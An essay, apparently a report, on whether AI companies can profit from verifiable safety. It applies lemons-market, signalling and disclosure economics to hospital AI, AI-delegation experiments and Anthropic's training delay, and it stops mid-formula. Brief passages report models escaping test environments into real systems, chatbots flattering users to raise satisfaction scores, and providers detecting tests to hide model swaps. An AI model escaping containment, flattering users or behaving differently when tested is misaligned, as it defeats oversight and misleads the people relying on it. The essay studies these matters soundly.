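# Commercial Incentives for AI Safety: Can Firms Compete on Verified Safety?

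## Safety as something a company could sell

In January 2026, two large companies launched AI models for hospitals, and both assured buyers that their products were safe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its version on 8 January, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, followed on 11 January. OpenAI (2026) promised "secure AI products", described several rounds of testing in which physicians looked for failures in the model, and offered support for compliance with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. Anthropic's sales page for hospitals, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, uses the slogan "AI you can trust" and quotes an unnamed customer who calls safety "non-negotiable in healthcare".

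In late 2025 Banner Health, a Phoenix-based group of 33 hospitals, gave its more than 55,000 employees a private chatbot that runs on Claude. Banner's chief technology officer gives privacy and accuracy as the reasons for choosing Claude in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Anthropic is targeting health systems with Claude*. By that account, Anthropic won a large customer partly because the customer thought its product was safer in both respects.

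Commercial incentives for AI safety are the profit motives, as opposed to legal or moral ones, that an AI company has for making its products safe. A safer model might win customers, sell at a higher price or cost less to insure. This requires someone on the buying side to notice the difference, and how easily they can depends on the kind of quality that safety is.

### Three kinds of quality

A firm that sells exactly what its rivals sell can compete only on price. Most firms try to avoid this through product differentiation, which means offering something rivals do not in order to win customers or charge more. Some differences are matters of taste, such as a chatbot's tone. Safety is more like durability in a washing machine, because nearly every buyer would take more of it at the same price. But testing and holding back releases cost money, and a firm recovers those costs only if buyers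 choose the safer product or pay more for it.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided product qualities by when the buyer discovers them, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson 1974) applied that division to sellers' claims. Buyers can judge a search quality, like the style of a dress, by inspection before paying. Lying about it gains the seller little, because shoppers see the dress before they buy it. Buyers discover an experience quality, like the taste of canned tuna, only after the purchase. Their main power over the seller is then to refuse to buy again, which is a weaker check than inspection before paying. Nelson's example is a stomach medicine. Shoppers can believe the claim that it treats upset stomachs, since a maker who attracts people with upset stomachs does best by selling them something for the stomach. But the claim that it is the *most soothing* remedy, like a claim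 to sell "the safest AI model," is uninformative, because the maker would say so even if it were the least soothing.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, the credence quality, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Car repair is the standard case. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one, which is why people advise asking for the old part back. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors differ from their patients in other ways too, so the figure is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that sellers treat customers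 differently if they can judge the advice.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's examples, the customer does not know what he needs. A hospital knows it needs a safe model but may never find out whether it has one. The effect on the seller's incentives is much the same, because a customer who never learns of a failure has no reason to switch to another seller.

A single product can have qualities of all three kinds. A hospital can see a model's menus and read its contract before signing, and it learns within weeks whether the letters the model drafts are any good, but other properties stay hidden for as long as it uses the model. "Safety" covers several different properties, so it does not fall into one class as a whole.

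### Four things that "safe" can mean

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of the most advanced AI companies, sorts the risks into intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms that emerge from how people live with AI, such as addiction. Sorting them by who suffers is more useful to a buyer and gives four attributes: reliable behaviour for the user, protection of the buyer's data, resistance to misuse by others, and avoidance of large-scale harm.

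**Reliable behaviour** means that the model does its job without dangerous mistakes. When it fails in a hospital, the patient suffers first, then the clinician and the hospital that answer for the result. Products differ widely in how often they give dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 notable language models and four specialised clinical tools on 100 real cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. For these cases, 29 board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the advice directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, a more than eightfold difference for a hospital choosing between them. Even the worst system did better than doing nothing, which would have carried that potential in 37%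 of cases.

A hospital would notice frequent mistakes if somebody competent read the output. But more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues counted were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, and an omission leaves nothing on the screen for a busy doctor to object to. Rare errors are even harder to notice. If a model gives disastrous advice once in 1,000 consultations, a hospital that carefully checks 500 of them has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no such case. Reliability is therefore an experience quality when errors are common and obvious, but becomes more like a credence quality as they become rarer or less visible.

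**Protection of the buyer's data** means that patient records do not leak and that nobody uses them for purposes the hospital did not agree to. When it fails, patients lose their privacy and the hospital faces regulators and lawsuits. The hospital can check some of this protection before buying. Muhammad Siddiqui, chief information officer of Reid Health in Indiana, told Becker's Hospital Review that a vendor gets no patient records unless it can say who sees the data, how long it is kept and what it is used for. He also wants contract terms, retention rules, access controls and audit logs, which record who opened what. Both OpenAI and Anthropic state that they do not train their models on patient data, but the hospital cannot observe whether they keep that promise. A breach may come to light years later, or may never be traceable to the vendor that caused it.

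**Resistance to misuse by others** means that the model refuses to help people such as a criminal who wants to break into a computer network. The victims of this misuse are seldom the customers who bought the model for honest work. A hospital that uses a model to summarise charts will never see how it responds to a request for attack software unless the hospital tests this itself, and testing it well takes specialist skill. A partial exception is a hospital that offers a chatbot to the public. An outsider may try to turn the chatbot against the hospital, which gives the hospital a stake in the model's resistance to misuse and some chance of noticing how it responds.

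**Avoidance of large-scale harm** concerns failures that could hurt very many people at once, such as a model that helps to cause an epidemic or one that its developer can no longer control. The hospital would suffer along with everyone else, but its own purchase hardly changes the risk. It also has almost no way to observe this attribute, because the danger may lie outside the product it bought. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, so they want inspectors to examine the whole company, including the AI systems it uses internally and how it makes decisions about safety. Nelson's remedy of not buying again doesn't work here either, because a customer learns little from years without a catastrophe and learns too late if one happens.

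### From the developer to the patient

The hospital in the opening example deals directly with the company that trained the model, but often there are other companies in between. A developer trains an AI model and sells access to it. A deployer builds a product or service on that model, or uses it in its own work. An end user types the question or reads the answer. Abridge and Ambience, for example, build tools for clinicians on OpenAI's models. Carta Healthcare, which extracts data from medical records, gets Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which puts one more company between the developer and the hospital. The patient has usually chosen none of these firms and may not know that a model was used.

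Each link weakens the connection between the person who would benefit from a safer model and the person who picks it. Data on predictive AI, an older technology that computes risk scores such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital, suggest that hospitals may do little picking. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the US hospitals using such tools in 2024 had some from the vendor of their electronic records system. Among hospitals with the market-leading records vendor, 90% used predictive AI, against 50% of the rest. Generative AI, which writes text, seems to spread in a similar way. A study reported by TechTarget found that hospitals with records software from Epic were 21.9 percentage points more likely to adopt it early than those with Oracle's. The researchers suspected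 that the records vendor and the budget mattered more than a hospital's ability to evaluate what it was getting. In such cases, a developer with a safer model would have to persuade the records company.

The deployer also affects how safe the final product is. The specialised clinical tools that Wu and colleagues tested look up medical sources before they answer, and as a group they made fewer dangerous errors than the best general-purpose models. A hospital therefore cannot judge the safety of its software from the underlying model alone, and the model's developer would need to know what others will build with it before promising that the product is safe.

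### Who does the checking

NIST, the US standards agency, classifies product checks by who does them: the supplier (first party), the purchaser (second party), or an independent body with no interest in the sale (third party).

A firm can do a great deal of work to support its safety claims. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians reviewed over 600,000 of its models' answers. Anthropic published results on medical calculations when it launched its hospital product, and reported that its newest model did better than earlier ones on the company's own honesty tests. Buyers may discount such claims even if they are true, because the seller decided what to measure and publish, and a less careful rival can write a paragraph that reads much the same. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compare an AI buyer to someone buying a car, who relies on safety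 standards and crash tests because the dealer's word is not enough.

Alternatively, customers can test a product themselves. AdventHealth, a hospital group in Florida, tried the business version of ChatGPT with about 1,500 users before moving to the hospital version, partly to learn what the risks were and how closely it could monitor the system, according to its chief AI officer in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals are betting on ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% had done so for bias, but only 71% had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. When the Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research questioned 25 health-system executives, 92% said their organisation evaluates outside AI tools before use, but only 11 of the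 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing them, as Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports. Some added that testing is difficult when the AI is built into another vendor's platform. A pilot can help a hospital judge how reliable a system is in its own wards, but it provides almost no information about misuse elsewhere.

An independent check spares each hospital from repeating the work and can use expertise that few hospitals have. In the study by Wu and colleagues, for example, university researchers and physicians ran the same cases on every system and kept part of the test private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. This kind of test can assess only what a model's output reveals. To learn how a company guards data or handles dangerous findings, the checker needs access to unpublished company information, and Brundage and colleagues observe that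 most outside assessments today are done without it.

These differences matter because buyers may not know that a product is safe, or it may have a reputation for safety that no one has shown it deserves. An executive at Atlantic Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, told Becker's that Claude was "hardwired to be cautious, honest." He based this on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. He may be right about the model, but the name of a training method is part of the seller's claim, and it takes a test to show whether the method worked.

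### Two conditions for a sale

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a standard formula from finance to express what an uncertain AI investment is worth to the firm that makes it:

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda \cdot \sigma(X)$$

Here E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is how widely outcomes may scatter around that average, λ is how much the buyer dislikes the scatter, and RAV is the risk-adjusted value. In an invented example, a hospital with a λ of 0.5 expects a model to save it $2 million a year, with a scatter of $1 million, so the model is worth $1.5 million a year to it. A steadier model with the same average and a scatter of $400,000 is worth $1.8 million, so the hospital would pay up to $300,000 a year more for it.

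That extra payment is the commercial incentive for safety, and it depends on two conditions. First, the buyer must care about the attribute. E(X) counts only the buyer's own gains and losses, so it excludes harm to outsiders (an externality) unless somebody makes the buyer pay for it. Second, the buyer must be able to tell which product has the attribute. If the two models look alike, the hospital will assume the same scatter for both and offer both sellers the same price. The careful seller may eventually give up, which economists call adverse selection.

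There are signs that business buyers care about some kinds of safety. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and note that sellers have resorted to unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to maintain sales. Hospitals compare AI vendors on security, reliability, fit with their daily work and return on investment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026). Security and reliability correspond to the first two attributes, but the list does not include misuse by strangers or large-scale harm. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are pessimistic about the second condition. They argue that companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to do so. Both conditions must hold for the same attribute.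 A hospital that worries most about missed diagnoses may still pay nothing extra for a model that misses fewer if it cannot count them.

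## Why safety claims that buyers cannot check earn no premium

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how adverse selection can drive a better product off the market even though some buyers would pay more than it costs to make. His example was the used car, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

### Akerlof's used cars

Someone who buys a new car knows only the odds that it is a lemon, but has a much better idea after driving it for a while. If the owner then sells it, buyers still know only the odds, because they can't tell a lemon from a good car. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. That price is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

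Akerlof compared bad cars driving out good ones to Gresham's law, the observation that bad money drives out good. He added that the comparison is imperfect, because people who spend bad coins and keep good ones can presumably tell them apart, while a car buyer cannot tell a good car from a bad one.

In the worst case nobody trades at all. Suppose the quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, and a buyer values such a car at

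$$1.5 \times \frac{p}{2} = 0.75\,p$$

Whatever the price, buyers would have to pay at least a third more than they expect the car to be worth, so they buy nothing.

In Akerlof's model, trade recovers if owners know no more about their cars than buyers do, because everyone then trades on the same estimate and no owner has a reason to hold back a car. An AI developer may likewise not know how safe its own model is. It then has no private knowledge that would drive it out of the market, but it cannot charge extra for safety. It also has little commercial reason to pay for tests if no customer would believe the results.

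### The argument in numbers

Suppose a safe AI product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its maker 85, while an unsafe one is worth 60 and costs 50. Both are worth making, but the safe one leaves more for buyer and seller to share, 15 compared with 10. If buyers could tell them apart, each would sell at a price between what it costs to make and what it is worth to the buyer.

Now suppose buyers know only that half of all products are safe. A product picked at random is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 to them, so they offer 80. The unsafe firm makes 30 on each sale. The safe firm would lose 5, so it leaves. Once buyers realise that only unsafe products remain, they offer no more than 60.

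More generally, if a share s of the products is safe, buyers offer 60 + 40s, and the safe firm stays only if

$$60 + 40s \ge 85, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \ge 0.625$$

A safe firm can cover its costs only if at least 62.5% of the products are safe, and even then it earns no premium. If 80% are safe, buyers offer 92 for every product, so the safe firm makes a profit of 7 and the unsafe firm makes 42.

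The owners in Akerlof's used-car market cannot change the quality of their cars, but an AI company can choose how much to spend on safety. In a hypothetical market of ten equal-sized firms, one firm spends 35 more per sale to make its unsafe product safe. This raises the average value of the products on the market by 4. Buyers cannot tell which products are safe, so all ten firms can charge 4 more, and nine-tenths of the increase goes to the firm's rivals. Akerlof observes that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. If firms care only about profit, a market of mostly safe products is therefore unlikely to stay that way.

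A firm that can prove its product is safe with a reliable check can charge up to 100, which is 15 above its other costs. In the half-safe market, which it would otherwise have to leave, the check is worth buying at any cost below 15 per sale. This is an upper limit because it assumes that buyers pay the full worth of what they get. If unsafe firms compete with one another and cut their price to 50, their customers keep a benefit of 10. To match that, the safe firm can charge no more than 90, which leaves only 5 per sale for the check. If the check costs more than that, proving safety is unprofitable even when buyers believe the proof.

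Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, think the AI market already works like Akerlof's used-car market, with buyers discounting all safety claims equally. They add a second explanation, that companies earn money by launching quickly and keeping users engaged. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear gets higher satisfaction scores while becoming less reliable. Better information would help a buyer who wants reliability but cannot see it, but it may do little for a user who enjoys the flattery. They concede that a trustworthy signal might not change behaviour if buyers choose mainly on price, convenience, speed or brand. They argue for certification but offer little direct evidence of how buyers choose.

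### An experiment with bad AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that evidence. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers converted into real money, and participants learned at once whether the answer was right. The researchers then replaced the ten systems with new ones, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

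Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, which is much worse than tossing a coin. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. They then varied the share of bad systems in the pool (30%, 60% or 90%) and what participants could see about each system:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had a high score, much as a real model can do well on a published test and badly in practice.
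- With full disclosure, they saw the quality of the system's training data as well, which exposed every bad system.

For each pool, 50 participants had no disclosure and 50 had partial disclosure. Another 30 had full disclosure, all with the worst pool.

These settings determine how often a delegated decision should be correct. Delegating makes sense for a typical participant when that rate is above 55%.

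| Share of bad systems | Choosing blindly | Choosing a system with a high accuracy score | Choosing with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67.5% | 80.6% | not tested |
| 60% | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 90% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

Participants without any information picked bad systems about as often as chance would predict. They also misjudged how much to delegate. Across the groups with no or partial disclosure, people delegated 60% of decisions in the best pool, 48% in the middle one and 33% in the worst, where a typical participant should not have delegated at all. Thirty rounds of immediate feedback did little to correct their beliefs. They overestimated the share of bad systems in the best pool and underestimated it in the other two.

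The accuracy score had no measurable effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. It cut the odds of picking a bad system by about 91% in the best pool, 60% in the middle pool and 55% in the worst. Earnings rose by 36 coins per ten decisions in the best pool, slightly more than one extra correct answer was worth, and by 24 coins in the middle pool. The gain in the worst pool was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

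In Erlei and colleagues' detailed results, scores made up for nearly two-thirds of the loss from a doubling of bad systems. Without scores, people in the middle pool earned 39 coins less per ten decisions than people in the best pool. With scores, they earned 14 coins less than that group. Erlei and colleagues say that the score was useful enough to offset the doubling, which is a slightly stronger claim than these results support.

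Full disclosure had a much larger effect. In the worst pool it raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more correct answers. These participants could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Making the other decisions themselves cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this, but the experiment did not test these explanations.

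This result is partly encouraging for a company hoping to sell proven safety. When fully informed people used an AI system, they almost always chose a good one, so bad sellers would have lost nearly all their business if buyers had proof. But even fully informed people did not use AI for everything it did better than they could.

The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. Prices were fixed, and the simulated sellers could not charge more for a good system, improve a bad one or leave the market. The results therefore cannot show whether anyone would pay a premium or whether good sellers would leave. Quality meant accuracy and sound training data, not safety. Participants saw every mistake immediately and could trust the labels, whereas a hospital may never discover an error and has to consider who wrote the label. Erlei and colleagues warn that if "bad" had meant unsafe,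 people might have underestimated the risks even with full disclosure.

### Trials, repeat purchases and several suppliers

A company can try an AI model before signing a large contract, stop paying for it later, and use several suppliers at once. These options, which used-car buyers mostly lack, should make quality easier to see and therefore easier to sell.

Developers of open-weight models publish them for any company to run, so customers can buy access to the same model from many competing hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to the hosts of six such models. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. Higher-priced hosts were consistently faster, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time, but the median correlation between price and accuracy was only +0.05.

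This is roughly what Akerlof's argument would predict, because customers notice a slow answer immediately but have to run tests to measure accuracy. It is not a clean test, since faster service may cost more to provide, and on easy tasks every host was equally accurate, so none had better accuracy to charge extra for. On harder tasks, accuracy varied widely. Eleven hosts of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored between 40% and 75% on the same set of mathematics problems.

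Good hosts had not disappeared, however, and some of them were cheap. The cheapest host's accuracy was more than five percentage points below the best host's in 28% of the combinations of model and task. Always choosing the most expensive host cost 3.67 times as much, and its accuracy still fell that far short in 17% of combinations. A buyer who ran tests and chose the cheapest reliable host with near-best accuracy typically paid half the price of the most expensive one. The buyer kept the gain from testing as a lower bill. When several sellers are equally good, proving quality may win a seller customers without earning it a higher price.

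Trials also have limits, even for judging accuracy. One host of Llama-3.3-70B did nearly as well as its rivals on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning, so a customer who had tried it only on knowledge questions would have been misled. Test results also go out of date. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases, usually because a host had become available or unavailable but occasionally because its accuracy had fallen.

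A dishonest seller can make testing even harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that bill for one model and secretly run another. The swap is difficult to detect because the customer sees only the answers. A provider might also run the advertised model whenever it recognises a test. The paper notes that even subtle cost-saving changes to a model might affect its safety.

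Rare failures are the hardest to compare in a trial. Suppose one model gives disastrous advice once in 1,000 answers and another does so once in 2,000. A hospital would have to check roughly 47,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An ordinary pilot would therefore probably not reveal that a developer had halved the rate of disastrous advice.

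Akerlof discusses repeat purchase, guarantees and licences as remedies. Repeat purchase works only if customers notice when a product performs badly.

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) tested whether people learn to judge an algorithm by using it. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed the number of dots in an image, with advice from an algorithm that always guessed much too low. Some received only the advice. Others also received an explanation of how the algorithm worked, the correct answer after each round, or both. Seeing the correct answers improved people's guesses. The explanation made them follow the advice less but did not improve their guesses, and people who received both did no better than those who received neither.

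Most participants who saw only the advice could not judge its quality. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), concluded that algorithms have traits of a credence good. The 2025 version gives that conclusion less weight because the result may depend on the task, and guessing dots is very different from medicine. But a hospital that never learns which of its model's answers were wrong is in much the same position as those participants, and a description of how the developer trained the model may not help the hospital much.

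Buyers can more easily act on what they do notice when they have several suppliers. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can easily switch between AI models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, found almost no relationship between a model's price and its use. Closed models, which their developers do not publish, kept their pricing power for critical work even though much cheaper open models were available. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data showing that closed models handled about 80% of the traffic from May to September 2025, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $0.23 for open models.

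A pure lemons market would not produce such a premium. Business customers evidently believe that some models are better and pay more for them. They also switch when the difference in quality shrinks. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their total use was still growing. The earlier share covers all closed models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the shift is large.

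Akerlof's model therefore fits AI best where failures are rare or hidden, or happen to someone other than the customer, and this includes much of what people mean by AI safety. It fits much less well where customers can judge quality themselves. They learn about speed and everyday competence through use and can reward both, and they can test for common errors if they are willing to pay for the work.

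### Investors who cannot tell either

Investors could reward safety even if customers do not, by paying more for a stake in a careful company. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young firms, are well placed to do this because they can question the founders before they invest. Reframe Venture, which trains venture capitalists in responsible AI, and two partner organisations surveyed 56 of these investors between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years of experience.

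Far fewer believed they could recognise such a company. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, writes in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that only 14%, or about eight people, rated their firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good". Just 27% said they had enough expertise in-house, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general.

Reframe Venture's partners present the survey as good news for business, since over 90% of respondents saw major investment opportunities in tools and services that make AI more trustworthy. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use the same survey to argue that investors cannot price something they cannot evaluate. Both could be right, because a shortage of reliable checks is also an opportunity for anyone who can supply them. But the sample is small, and investors who already cared about the subject may have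 been more likely to answer. "Responsible AI" also covers more than safety, including how a company handles data. The published figures describe investors' beliefs and include no example of an investor paying more for a company because it was safer.

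## When a company's own safety promise is credible

Even without an outside check, buyers can sometimes learn something from what a company does. The economist Michael Spence explained how in a 1973 paper on job applicants. Employers cannot see directly how able an applicant is, and a degree may teach nothing useful for the job. But if able people find studying easier, a higher wage for graduates can make the effort worthwhile for them and not for anyone else. Employers can then tell who is able by who has a degree. An AI company could similarly send a credible signal of safety, meaning an action that a safe firm can manage but an unsafe firm would not find worth copying.

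### What a signal must cost

In the earlier example, a safe AI product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 85 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 60 and costs 50. Suppose buyers will pay 100 to any firm that takes some visible action and 60 to any that does not. The action costs a safe firm *c*ₛ per sale and an unsafe imitator *c*ᵤ.

A safe firm that takes the action earns 100 − 85 − *c*ₛ, or 15 − *c*ₛ. If it does nothing, buyers offer 60, which is less than the product costs to make, so it leaves the market and earns nothing. It will therefore pay up to 15 for the signal. An unsafe firm earns 60 − 50 = 10 if it does nothing and 100 − 50 − *c*ᵤ if it copies the safe firm, so copying stops being worthwhile once it costs 40. The signal works if

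$$c_s \le 15 \quad \text{and} \quad c_u \ge 40$$

An action that costs both firms the same cannot meet both conditions. This rules out spending a lot of money in public, for instance on advertising, because the unsafe firm saves 35 on every product it makes and can easily outspend the safe one. Once price competition drives unsafe firms' prices down to cost, the safe firm has only 5 per sale left to spend on a signal, but an imitator would still pay up to 40 to pass as safe.

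The safe firm needs an action that is cheap for it *because* its product is safe. A promise to compensate customers for every failure is one candidate, since the maker of a reliable model would pay far less than the maker of an unreliable one. But it works only for failures that customers notice and can trace to the model.

### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one of the company's aims as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values and intentions. Amodei said that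 no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy him. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei calls the six weeks Anthropic lost "substantial", because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had warned investors in its share sale prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

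The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the effect on capabilities much lower. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland et al., 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). One reason to expect a small effect is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which makes up for part of the lost time (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). The group expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to that rule for as long as AI was speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar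 work about four weeks later.

These figures are about when capabilities arrive, not money. A six-week gap before the next product could reduce sales even if it hardly changed the long-run pace of AI. Still, nothing suggests that investors saw a heavy cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is hard to interpret because, as the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

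Even if the delay was expensive, it probably fails the other half of the test, because a careless developer could postpone a training run for six weeks at much the same cost. Such a developer might be running late anyway, perhaps because its chips had not arrived, and claim that it was being cautious. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Amodei has invited independent evaluators to work inside the company, partly so that outsiders can verify commitments of this kind, but customers cannot check the delay for themselves.

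A six-week delay to fix security has a lower net cost for a company that cares about security, because that company values the improvement. Spence's argument requires such a difference. In the worked example, though, the difference has to be at least 25, a quarter of the product's price, and there is no sign that it is that large. The delay would also be evidence of Anthropic's priorities rather than of its next model's safety.

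Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 comes closer to a real signal. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as Tech Trenches recounts. This wait was longer and involved a finished product, which the public knew about from April. But withholding a model as too dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. A firm with no interest in safety might do it for that reason, so a customer can't be sure whether the decision shows a commitment to safety.

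A company's signals to investors can also undercut its signals to customers. Customers have more reason to believe in a sacrifice if it was expensive, but a company about to sell shares has an incentive to make its sacrifices look small. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that the company would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did.

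Amodei puts more weight on a different audience, the people Anthropic wants to hire. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Recruits can judge such a practice better than customers can, because they soon see it from the inside, and they can leave if it proves hollow. But the account of recruits' influence is Amodei's own, and Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

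### When silence counts against a company

A safe company may be able to make its promise credible by publishing its test results, without any expensive gesture. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this could force every other company to publish too.

In a simple example, five developers have models that score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test. Each can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but none can lie. Buyers will pay an extra 1 for each point. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Buyers then assume the remaining three score 30, their average, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the one with 30 follows. Only the developer with 10 gains nothing by publishing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists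 call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, buyers could learn how safe each model was without laws or inspectors.

This argument depends on buyers taking silence as bad news, which they can do only if developers have no other reason to stay silent. Suppose publishing costs each developer 25, because of legal risk or because rivals learn from the results. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish. The one with 50 stays silent, because it would keep only 25 after publishing but gets 30 by not publishing. Three of the five developers are now silent, and buyers treat a middling model and a terrible one alike.

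AI developers have many innocent reasons for disclosing little about safety. A developer may not know how safe its model is, or it may fear that candidly describing its failures could give plaintiffs evidence against it. Eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite reported cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

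Rivals are a third reason developers may withhold safety evidence. Tech Trenches notes that when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks that even well-meaning developers find it burdensome to let evaluators in, because they have intellectual property to protect. Competition can also weaken the incentive to publish because a developer that proves it is nearly as safe as the market leader makes a price war between them more likely. It may prefer to leave buyers unsure how safe it is.

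The argument also assumes that nobody can publish something false or misleading, but developers choose their own tests and write their own risk reports. Mowshowitz values these reports, which often contain facts that embarrass the company, but he doesn't see how to set requirements for them that a developer couldn't easily game. He gives the example of Anthropic, which wrote one safety document to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

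Honest disclosure can also be hard to interpret. US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about the risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. Anthropic may be running greater risks, or it may be franker about them. It disclosed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. A developer that reports no such incidents may have had none or may not have looked for them.

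Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, built an economic model of this last problem. Two AI companies each choose between a basic model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to provide. The maker of the reliable model can buy a certificate that is always truthful, but only a fraction λ of users understand it. The others notice only price and speed. The reliable product's average advantage in the eyes of users is therefore

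$$\Delta = \lambda v - \ell$$

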